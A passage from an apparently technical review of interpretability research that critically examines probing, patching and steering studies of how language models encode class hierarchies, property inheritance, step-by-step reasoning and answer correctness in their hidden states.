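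Diera and Scherp also reversed the word order and expected the probe to give the opposite label. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponyms, which they interpret as a bias in how models encode direction. A probe that compares how broad the two words are would also reverse its answer, so passing this test would not rule out that shortcut. Their patching experiments do not rule it out either. They edited the features with the largest probe weights and measured the effect on the probe's prediction, not on the model's output, so they make no claim about what the model uses.

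### A stricter test of stored links

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They took nouns from a corpus annotated with word senses, drew the two words in each pair from different sentences, and used no word in both training and test pairs. They show how much this last choice matters with a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues, in which a hypernym probe on BERT scored above 0.90 when the narrower word had appeared in training but below 0.60 when both words were new.

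Their probe computes a score for each relation r from the hidden states e of the two words:

z = e₁ᵀ Wᵣ e₂

Because the formula multiplies the two states, the effect of one word can depend on the other, so the argument about dogs and furniture no longer applies. But the probe can still use the shortcut of judging how broad each word is if all hidden states share a constant component, because the product then includes terms that depend on only one word.

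To correct for the mix of labels, Cao and colleagues trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the original probe's. On the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 0.25 above this control for hypernyms and 0.22 for hyponyms. When they required the probe to be right in both word orders, the margins fell to 0.18 and 0.17.

They also tested transitivity by training the probe only on direct links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, and having it classify indirect ones, such as robin to animal. Lin and Ng had reported in 2022 that when a probe on BERT got both direct links right, it also got the indirect link right about 80% of the time, but their training data included indirect links. With only direct links in training, the probe's margin over the control on Llama averaged 0.15 for hypernyms and 0.12 for hyponyms. The margin shrank as the number of links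 grew, and at nine links the probe did worse than the control.

This decline probably occurred because the probe relied partly on some resemblance between the words, which fades as more links separate them. Distant pairs should have been easier for a probe that compared only breadth, because they usually differ more in breadth. The result is weak evidence about whether Llama can chain links together, because the words came from unrelated sentences and nothing prompted the model to connect them.

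### Mapping a child to its parent

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) removed the breadth shortcut by making the probe choose among parents at the same level. For Tokyo, the probe had to pick Japan over other countries, which are equally broad. The paper tested four models on hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only links the model could identify in a multiple-choice question.

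Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, derives its directions from the model's own computation:

1. Run the model on a prompt that contains a child and its parent. Take the child's hidden state s at one layer and the average hidden state o of the parent's tokens at a later layer.
2. Approximate the model's computation between these two points as o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W is an average over eight examples of the Jacobian, which records how much each coordinate of o changes when a coordinate of s changes slightly.
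3. Reverse the approximation. A low-rank inverse, W†, converts parent states into directions in the space of child states. The vector for parent c is the average of W†(o − b) over examples with that parent, rescaled to length 1.
4. For a child with hidden state h, predict the parent whose vector v has the largest product v·h.

The researchers trained the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Although the location map is not trained on Asia, the vector for Japan still requires examples of places in Japan.

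To test whether the model uses these directions, they changed the child's state at every layer:

h′ = h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

An edit succeeds if it makes the new parent more probable than the old one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified 75% of parents, and 56% of its edits succeeded. A linear classifier trained directly on labelled child states identified 55% of parents, and 35% of its edits succeeded, even though its training data included some of the test examples.

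The two main controls are weaker than their scores make them appear. When the researchers shuffled the parent labels, accuracy on Llama fell from 75% to 0.7%. But they shuffled only the test labels and gave each child a parent other than its own, so every correct prediction became an error and the shuffled score could not have exceeded 25%. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would also use random labels when building the vectors. The method's correct choices among parents at the same level are stronger evidence against the breadth shortcut.

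The other control replaced each edit with a random vector of the same length. This succeeded in 0.14% of cases, but almost any meaningful direction would do better than a random one. In a more revealing test, the researchers applied each edit to an item with a third parent, such as an edit from Japan to China on a city in India. The model then got 21% of its previously correct answers wrong, so the edits are fairly specific but sometimes affect items with other parents.

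A single map for all five domains still identified 66% of parents on Llama, but only 36% of its edits succeeded. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect the output differ between domains. This is evidence against the model using one general "is a" direction for both cities and animals. However, the single map had a slight disadvantage because its training data included links that the model had not learned.

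### Readable but hard to change

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right parent 80% of the time, but only 12% of its edits succeeded. Sakata and colleagues interpret this to mean that the information is decodable but has little influence on the model's predictions.

Their follow-up experiment suggests a more complicated explanation. They edited the direct parent of 50 organisms in Qwen3 14B, then asked the model about the parent and the grandparent. When the new parent belonged to the same broader class as the old one, such as when a dolphin was moved from one order of mammals to another, 82% of edits succeeded. When it belonged to a different class, only 2% did, yet the model's answer about the broader class still changed as intended in 80% of those cases. The directions therefore affect the model's answers about organisms even when they don't change its answer about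 the parent.

The success rate also depends on the prompt. When plain statements replaced multiple-choice questions, the rate for organisms rose from 57% to 80% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 41% to 63% on Qwen3 8B. A low score can also mean that the edit used the wrong direction, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. The 12% therefore does little to show that Qwen3 14B makes no use of an organism's class, though it is good evidence that probe accuracy does not predict how well an edit will work.

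The follow-up experiment also tested whether editing one link changes the conclusions that depend on it. If Tokyo's country becomes France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should change all three answers changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

The continent changed more often than the country, and in at least a third of cases it changed although the country did not. This should not happen if the model inferred the continent from the edited country. A simpler explanation is that the vector for France already contains information about Europe, so adding it shifts both answers directly. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change spreads step by step through the hierarchy. The experiment shows that the model stores related classes in the hierarchy as related directions.

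### Which layers the edits depend on

Because the main edits act on every layer, their success says nothing about location. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues also restricted the edits to particular layers:

| Layers edited | Depth fraction | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | whole model | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 40% |
| 12 to 21 | 0.38 to 0.66 | 4% |
| 21 to 30 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.2% |

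Layers 12 to 21 almost exactly match Panchal's middle third, and editing them had hardly any effect. Yet with the settings that worked best on validation data, the researchers read the child's state from the middle third of all four models, at depth fractions of 0.38 to 0.63. In Llama, this was layer 12, so they derived the directions from a layer just past those where adding them works.

The likely reason is that the edit changes only the last token of the child's name, and later tokens have to get the information from there through attention. If they have mostly done so by layer 12, changing the name's token after that comes too late. The model could still use the class in the middle layers, but at later tokens, which the experiment did not edit. Similar edits at the last token of the prompt could test this.

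### Inheriting an invented property

The experiments so far test which class something belongs to. Property inheritance adds a step, because the model has to apply a fact about the class to its member. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* using invented properties. They told a model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable too. The model cannot have memorised the answer, but it must have learned in training that robins are birds.

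Psychologists have long debated whether people answer such questions by consulting a stored hierarchy or by judging how similar the two categories are. Reliance on similarity would explain why people extend a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins. To distinguish between these explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues combined 2,016 true pairs of class and member with an equal number of false pairs, half of them chosen for high similarity. For example, a bee is more similar to birds in general than a penguin is, by a measure based on human judgements.

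Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave the right answer 79% to 85% of the time on the pairs built with this measure. The probability they gave to "yes" rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68). When the question named a different property from the one in the premise, the models usually answered "no", so they were not simply judging whether, for example, robins are birds.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that holds the variable "the second category is a kind of the first". Swapping this subspace between a true pair and a false one should reverse the model's answer. As a control, they trained the same method to make the model output "chart" or "view" instead of "yes" or "no", and this control always worked less well.

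The swaps worked best around the last token of the second category, which is "robins" in the example. In Mistral 7B, the effect was strongest at layer 10 of 32, a depth fraction of 0.31. In Gemma 2 9B, it was strong from layer 10 to layer 20 of 42, or 0.24 to 0.48. Mistral's peak and the start of Gemma's range both fall before the middle third of the layers. Swaps at the first category had little effect, as expected, because the model has not yet processed the second category at that point and so cannot have compared the two.

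The researchers tested whether the subspace encodes only class membership by using the hardest pairs, which are members unlike their class and non-members that resemble it. The table gives the best results for each model, using the similarity measure based on human judgements.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Swaps, all kinds of pair | Swaps, hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
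| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle class membership with similarity. The drop was much smaller, from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85, with a second measure based on how people use words in text.

However, the first two columns of figures show that the swaps succeed about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. If a model already attributes the properties of birds to bees, copying the relevant state from a question about bees will produce "yes", and the test will count this as a failure of the subspace. The drop on hard pairs may therefore reflect the models' own mistakes. The models do mix similarity with class membership somewhere, but the swaps cannot show whether they do so in this subspace or before it.

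The experiment also locates only part of the inference. Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately targeted the judgement that robins are birds, not the step that transfers the property from one to the other. The model makes that judgement by recalling a stored fact, even though answering the complete question requires an inference.

### Invented hierarchies in the prompt

The standard dataset for hierarchies that exist only in the prompt is PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, whose generated problems are much like the one about Milo the zorp. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used it to study Llama-2 7B, a 32-layer model, as it wrote out its reasoning.

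Probes were trained to classify pairs of words as related ("zorps are flims"), negatively related ("zorps are not red") or unrelated, using the concatenated hidden states of the two words. The training and test sets used different invented words. A linear probe failed. A four-layer MLP probe performed best at layers 10 to 15 (depth fractions of 0.31 to 0.47) and worse in later layers.

Dutta and colleagues take the linear probe's failure as a sign that information moves between words nonlinearly, but this probe would miss the match even if a model copied "zorp" into the state for "flim" linearly. The probe reads the two states placed end to end and adds up a separate contribution from each. As with dogs and furniture, it therefore cannot check whether the second word's state refers to the first word in particular. The probe of Cao and colleagues, which multiplies the two states, would be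 a fairer test.

A more serious limitation is that all the related pairs were linked explicitly in the prompt, so their two words shared a sentence, while unrelated pairs came from separate hierarchies. The MLP may therefore have detected which words occurred together. To find inference, a probe would have to detect that Milo is a grent when no sentence mentions both, and distinguish this from a false pair whose words are equally far apart in the text.

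Dutta and colleagues found other signs of a change halfway through the model. They applied the model's output layer to each attention head and looked at the most likely token. From about layer 16, heads increasingly predicted words that followed the current word in the prompt, whereas earlier heads mostly reflected associations from training. All the heads that wrote the answer were also at layer 16 or later. They call this a "functional rift" between earlier layers, which pass information between related words, and later layers, which write the answer.

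This makes the middle of the model a transition between two stages rather than the place where reasoning is concentrated. The evidence for a sharp boundary also depends on the method. Like the logit lens, it favours later layers, because it could miss a head in layer 8 that contributes to the conclusion but whose output doesn't resemble any particular token.

The written reasoning also makes each step easier than it looks. If the model has written "Milo is a zorp. Zorps are flims. Milo is a", the correct next word is "flim", the last class it mentioned. The model can get this right by copying that word, without using transitivity. The results fit this explanation. Attention heads that mattered for inference steps also supported copying and choosing what to write next, and the researchers could switch off 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads at any one step while keeping at least 88% of its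 accuracy.

### A probe for the final answer

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on PrOntoQA in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each probe read the hidden state at the end of a written step. At every step, they trained the probe to predict whether the problem's final answer is true or false.

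The probes scored 91.7% on DeepSeek and Gemma and 91.8% on Llama. These scores do not show that the models track each inference, because no probe had to identify what a particular step established. A probe could also succeed late in the chain, where the text has nearly reached the answer, or use a cue in the question. The close agreement between the three models may mean that the score depends largely on the data, for instance on unequal numbers of true and false answers. The paper trained probes at every layer but reports only one score per model, so the results cannot help locate the reasoning.

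In a causal test, Ye and colleagues corrupted one step of the reasoning, removed all later steps and measured how much each model's preference for the right answer changed. It fell by 84% in DeepSeek and 21% in Llama, according to the paper's tables (its text swaps the two figures). In Gemma it rose by 52%, although the model had answered 99% of the problems correctly. The probe score was the same for DeepSeek, which depended most on its written steps, and Gemma, which seemed to do better without them.

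Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's written reasoning on this task is a justification after the fact, but the design allows other explanations. Cutting off the later steps shortens the text between question and answer, which may itself help the model answer correctly. A typical corruption also changes "every" to "no", which could push a model towards "false", the right answer to some of the questions. Replacing one step with a false statement of the same form and keeping the rest of the chain would separate these effects.

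### Does following a tree count?

Researchers have also probed for the shape of the whole hierarchy. In 2021, Limisiewicz and Mareček applied the depth and distance probes from research on grammar to WordNet. According to Cao and colleagues, the probes predicted depth and distance from about 20 dimensions of BERT's hidden states. The word pairs always came from the same sentence, which may have made the task easier.

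*H-Probes* (2026) probed a 14-billion-parameter language model for depth and distance in trees as the model worked through them. Both were recovered best at layers 25 to 35. In a 40-layer model such as Qwen3 14B, those layers would be 63% to 88% of the way through the model, mostly above the middle third. The study also deleted the subspaces its probes had found and, for comparison, random subspaces and principal components. Results were mixed beyond the study's own trees, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks.

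Following a tree is only part of ontological inference. Inferring that Milo is a grent requires moving up the tree, and a model that loses track of its position will get this wrong. Only upward paths support such a conclusion, and distance alone does not distinguish them from paths between siblings. A model can also find the route between two numbered points without treating either as a class, and knowing the route is not enough to infer that Milo inherits a striped tail from grents.

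A probe for inheritance would have to distinguish between two prompts that both state that all grents have striped tails, where Milo is a grent only in the first. Only the first prompt supports the conclusion that Milo has a striped tail, but the tree around Milo has the same shape in both, so depth and distance are identical.

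## Predicting and correcting reasoning errors from hidden states

Most of the probes described so far decode the content of a model's reasoning, such as which digits a Sudoku row contains or whether Milo is a grent. A correctness probe instead predicts whether the reasoning is right, so it could in principle detect an error before the model states its answer. But a model can represent the facts of a puzzle without representing its own mistakes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between a model's output and the world, and the model need not represent that relation.

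Yes-or-no questions illustrate the difference. Let t be +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and define a in the same way for the model's answer. The model is right when t × a = +1. This is another exclusive-or, so if the hidden state stores t and a along two directions, a linear probe can read either one but not whether they match. A program can still detect errors by comparing the prediction of a probe for t with the model's answer. However, a model that represents t clearly will usually answer correctly, so many errors probably occur where the probe for t is also unreliable.

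*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) compared two kinds of probe in four models that process images and text. The models had to pick the only valid subset from a set of items. One probe predicted whether an item belonged to that subset, and the other predicted whether the model's whole answer would be valid. The probe for single items was more accurate. Recognising likely items is easier than finding a combination that works, so the paper does not conclude that the models had already solved the task internally.

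### Judging the steps of a puzzle

*A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability* (Atanas and Liu, 2025) introduced ArrangementPuzzle, a set of puzzles about where people sit and which colours they wear. Each puzzle has exactly one solution and no redundant clues. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of 10,000 two-person puzzles. Worked examples in the prompt led the model to phrase its steps in a fixed way, so a program could extract each claim about the arrangement and check it against the solution.

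Atanas and Liu then trained a small neural network to predict whether a claim was correct from the hidden states of the claim's last five tokens. Accuracy on new puzzles was above 80% at most layers. The best five of the model's 32 layers were 15, 17, 23, 25 and 30. Only the first two are in the middle third, and the others are 72% to 94% of the way through the model. A network given all five layers did little better than one given a single layer, so the layers probably hold much the same information.

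The data split was unusually strict, since no test puzzle could be turned into a training puzzle by swapping names and colours or reordering the clues. But 80% may not be far above what a classifier could score by always answering "correct". If every claim in the solved puzzles is true, half the claims in the unsolved puzzles are true, and all puzzles contain the same number of claims, then 67.6% + 16.2% = 83.8% of all claims are true. Atanas and Liu don't report the actual share of true claims or the score of a classifier that reads only the text.

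The labels also measure only whether a claim matches the solution, which is narrower than whether the reasoning is sound. A claim counts as correct even if the model guessed it and nothing in the clues or earlier steps supports it. The network may therefore be extracting who sits where and comparing that with the claim.

In a second experiment, Atanas and Liu looked for abstract reasoning by comparing hidden states for two kinds of line pair in computer-generated solutions. One kind consisted of identical lines from logically different puzzles, and the other of corresponding lines from puzzles that differed only in names and colours. The identical lines had more similar hidden states at the embedding layer, but the corresponding lines had more similar ones in layers 10 to 20 (depth fractions of 0.31 to 0.63). This fits the idea that the middle layers represent logical structure. However,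 corresponding lines also come at the same point in a solution and follow sentences with the same wording apart from names and colours, while the identical lines came at different points. Hidden states that recorded only their position and the type of the preceding sentences would give the same result.

### A direction for correct answers

A correctness probe is most useful when it provides information that the model's own answer does not. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that hidden states contain a lot of this information. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they took the hidden state at the end of the correct answer and subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored each answer to a new question by the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

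Armstrong and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, the science questions that Sahoo and colleagues also used. Choosing the answer with the highest score was right 45% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, compared with only 35% to 48% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. They concluded that the models contained more information about correctness than was reflected in their outputs.

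The gap is weak evidence that the models encode more knowledge than they can express, because the baseline is easy to beat. It scored each answer separately by its probability given the question, without showing the model the alternatives. A model might do better if the prompt listed the options and asked it to choose one, so it may be able to express some of the apparently hidden knowledge in a better format. The direction also drew on 50 labelled questions, while the baseline used none.

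Armstrong and colleagues also placed the best layer at 56% to 70% of the way through all five models and called this depth universal. But they searched only from 60% to 90% (the layer nearest 60% in a 16-layer model is at 56%), so they could not have found a better layer in most of the middle third. Their own figures also contradict the claim for Llama 3.2 1B, where the direction was 44.7% accurate at the selected layer but 53.2% accurate at layer 12 of 16, or 75% depth.

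The direction also did not represent correctness in general. When the team derived it from science questions and used it to choose sensible endings for short passages, three models did 11 to 27 percentage points worse than with their own probabilities.

Comparisons with stronger baselines have found smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an error detector that already used information from the model's output. AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. It rose by 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the baseline was already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states changed the accuracy of predicting correct answers by −2.5 to +3.0 percentage points compared with the best prompt features, which is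 within the noise.

### Flawed reasoning with a correct answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine leading models could notice flawed reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems without the strong clue of a wrong final answer. The researchers removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one, but left the final answers valid. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. When the models graded the flawed solutions, the best, Claude Fable 5, noticed a flaw in 83.4% of them, and GPT-5 in only 51.6%.

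The team trained linear probes on the open-weight model GPT-oss-20B to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probes read the hidden state at the solution's last token, before the model began its evaluation. The training data consisted of valid solutions that the model later accepted and flawed ones that it later rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, accuracy peaked at about 89% at layer 18 of 24. On flawed solutions that the model accepted, accuracy fell below 50%.

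Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a valid answer corrupts the model's representation of invalid reasoning. The comparison does not establish that, because the flawed solutions the model rejected also had valid answers. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict. In the training data, the model accepted every valid solution and rejected every flawed one, so the labels for validity and verdict were identical. A probe for the verdict would be wrong about exactly the flawed solutions the model accepts.

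The types of flaw may also have differed between the training and test solutions. The leading models caught most circular arguments but often missed deleted steps. If GPT-oss-20B did the same, the probe was trained mainly on circular arguments, some of them full of invented principles, and then tested on otherwise ordinary solutions with a missing line. The team's control with random labels cannot rule out that the probe relied on a cue such as the invented principles.

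A second probe, whose training data included flawed solutions that the model had accepted, still scored close to chance on such cases. This is better evidence that the last token contains little linearly readable information about those flaws. The result is discouraging for error detection whatever its cause, because a separate detector would be most useful for the errors that the model misses.

Patching gave clearer evidence that the final answer matters. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the model had accepted, added one to the final answer, and copied the hidden states of the changed answer into the original run.

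| Model | Verdicts that changed, all layers patched | Verdicts that changed, one layer patched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.6% | 14.2% (layer 16) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 47.2% (layer 15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 27.6% (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.6% | 44.1% (layer 72) |

The single layer in each model is the one where the probes were most accurate. Patching every layer at the answer's tokens is close to editing the answer in the text, and for the three Qwen models the two had almost the same effect. The reasoning before the answer did not change, so the verdict depends on the answer. But the patched solution has a wrong answer as well as a flawed argument. A model may reject it only because the answer is wrong, so the experiment does not show that the correct answer had kept the model from detecting the flaw.

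### Longer lists of facts

Content probes can also fail as problems get larger. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models shuffled statements such as "James is in front of Andrew" and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. They also tested rewordings with the same meaning, such as "Andrew is behind James".

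At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, a depth fraction of 0.81, a linear probe predicted the right answer to reworded problems with an AUROC of 0.98 when the problems involved 16 people, 0.75 with 64 and 0.54 with 256. Each figure comes from only 30 pairs of prompts. With 15 "yes" and 15 "no" answers, the AUROC of random scores would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the overall fall is clear, but the difference between 0.75 and 0.54 could be due to chance.

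The fall does not measure how many inferences the model can chain together, because one statement is enough to answer the question. A person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, which shows which end it is. With 256 people, the model has to find that statement among 255. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. They also note that the answer may still be present elsewhere in the model or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The AUROC also depended on wording. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it was 0.90 for 256 people with the original wording but 0.65 with the new one.

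The short problems show the opposite pattern, in which the probe does much better than the model. With up to 32 people, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.92 on problems with familiar relations, although the model answered "yes" almost every time. For "in front of" and "behind", its average preference for "yes" was 1.58, and the signal from the individual problem was only 0.63, too weak to turn the answer into "no". (Logical validity may show a similar split: *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites a study of it by Sudheendra and Srivastava, *When decodability is not enough*.)

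If the model favours "yes" by a fixed amount, subtracting that amount from its score for "yes" on every question should help, and no probe is needed to decide when to do so. Errors that differ from one question to the next are harder to correct.

### Steering towards the correct answer

One way to correct reasoning errors is to steer against the direction an error probe has found. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to recognise examples in which an error spreads through the reasoning, then steered along the probe's weight vector at layer 21. The results were no different from those of steering along random directions.

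An early summary of that experiment seemed to show a large effect, with error rates between 5.3% and 30.3%. The paper attributes this to how the summary pooled the examples. Two groups of 66 examples had error rates close to 0% and a third group of 66 had a rate of about 94%, so the average is about 31% at any steering strength and in any direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that a probe's weights often make a poor steering vector, so the corrected result does not rule out that another direction would work.

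*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* built a separate direction for each question, with much more striking results. The researchers copied each hidden state from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the final answer was now correct and "failed" if it was not. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the averages of a question's recovering and failed states, its direction is

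d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model produced its answer, they rotated the prompt's last hidden state to point along d, without changing its length. They did this once per question, at layer 29 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the average accuracy over 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, arithmetic and everyday-knowledge questions.

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
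|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no rotation | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought, no rotation | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |
| Rotation to the question's failed average | 9% | 16% |

The question-specific directions beat the chains of thought they came from, and LLaMA wrote an average of only 19 tokens per question instead of 197. But the researchers needed the correct answer to every question to build them. Each token in a chain provided a candidate state, so there were about 197 per question, and the researchers used the answer key to decide which ones counted as recovering. An average of states that already produce the correct answer is likely to produce it too, so the 85% result shows that a suitable direction usually exists, but not that the model could find it unaided.

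The failed states suggest that many of these directions simply encode an answer. Eight of the 25 tasks have two possible answers, so guessing on those eight would give an average of 16% over all 25, even if every other answer were wrong. Rotating towards the average of the failed states gave LLaMA only 9%. Unless many of its outputs were unusable, the rotation must often have pushed the model towards the wrong option, much as the other directions pushed it towards the right one. A useful control would label states by whether they produce a particular wrong answer, build the directions in the same way, and measure how often the model then gives that answer.

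This would also explain why the average direction for a task had no effect. If the answer is "yes" for half the questions in a task and "no" for the other half, averaging their directions cancels the part that carries the answer. The test favored finding an effect, because the average included the same questions the researchers then tested.

Carrying an answer explains the arithmetic results less fully. With the rotation, LLaMA generated about 39 tokens per GSM8K question, including intermediate calculations, despite an instruction in the prompt not to show any steps. The rotation may therefore have worked partly by restoring a short chain of thought.

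The researchers also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of the immediate answers. They rotated only late hidden states, so the experiment is not evidence that the middle layers are the best place for a correction.

Choosing between several finished answers avoids editing hidden states, but it has the same problem. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each of a set of trivia questions. The model's default answer was right 36.0% of the time, and always picking a correct answer when there was one would have raised this to 46.7%. Picking the answer that scored highest along their correctness direction gave 35.3%. They attribute this to the difference in format between the short answers used to find the direction and the longer ones the model wrote.

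### Intervening when a probe reports an error

Panchal's proposal includes interventions that a probe would guide. Such a system can make a model worse even if its probe is fairly accurate, because most models are right more often than they are wrong on the tasks people give them. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong without any intervention. The probe flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. The intervention repairs a share r of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share s of the flagged right ones. The change in accuracy is

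e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·s

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 puzzles wrong, and the probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. That makes 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones flagged. If the intervention repairs 30% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 20% of the flagged right ones, it repairs 24 answers and spoils 36. In this example, the intervention must be more than 2.25 times as likely to repair a flagged wrong answer as to spoil a flagged right one to improve the model's accuracy.

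A probe that only predicts errors gives very little information about how to correct them. Knowing that an answer is wrong is enough to correct it on a yes-or-no question, but in Sudoku it still leaves eight other digits. A probe that reads the contents of the board is more helpful, because it can detect that a row already contains a 4 and so identify the rule the model is about to break. To correct the error by editing the model's representation of that fact, researchers would also have to show that the model uses the direction they edit.

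When a probe predicts an error, it is safer to have the model solve the problem again, or to pass its answer to a separate checker, than to edit the hidden states. A false alarm then mainly wastes time, although a second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Probes are easiest to validate on Sudoku and explicit class hierarchies, but they are least needed there because a short program can check every step exactly. Their practical value depends on whether they still work on problems that no program can check.

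Any system that steers a model when a probe predicts an error also needs a test that does not depend on that probe, because steering can stop the probe from predicting an error while the model still gives the wrong answer. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses a suitable design to test whether correctness directions can improve reasoning. It chooses the settings on validation problems, pairs every steered solution with an unsteered solution to the same new problem, and records whether the final answer changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong.
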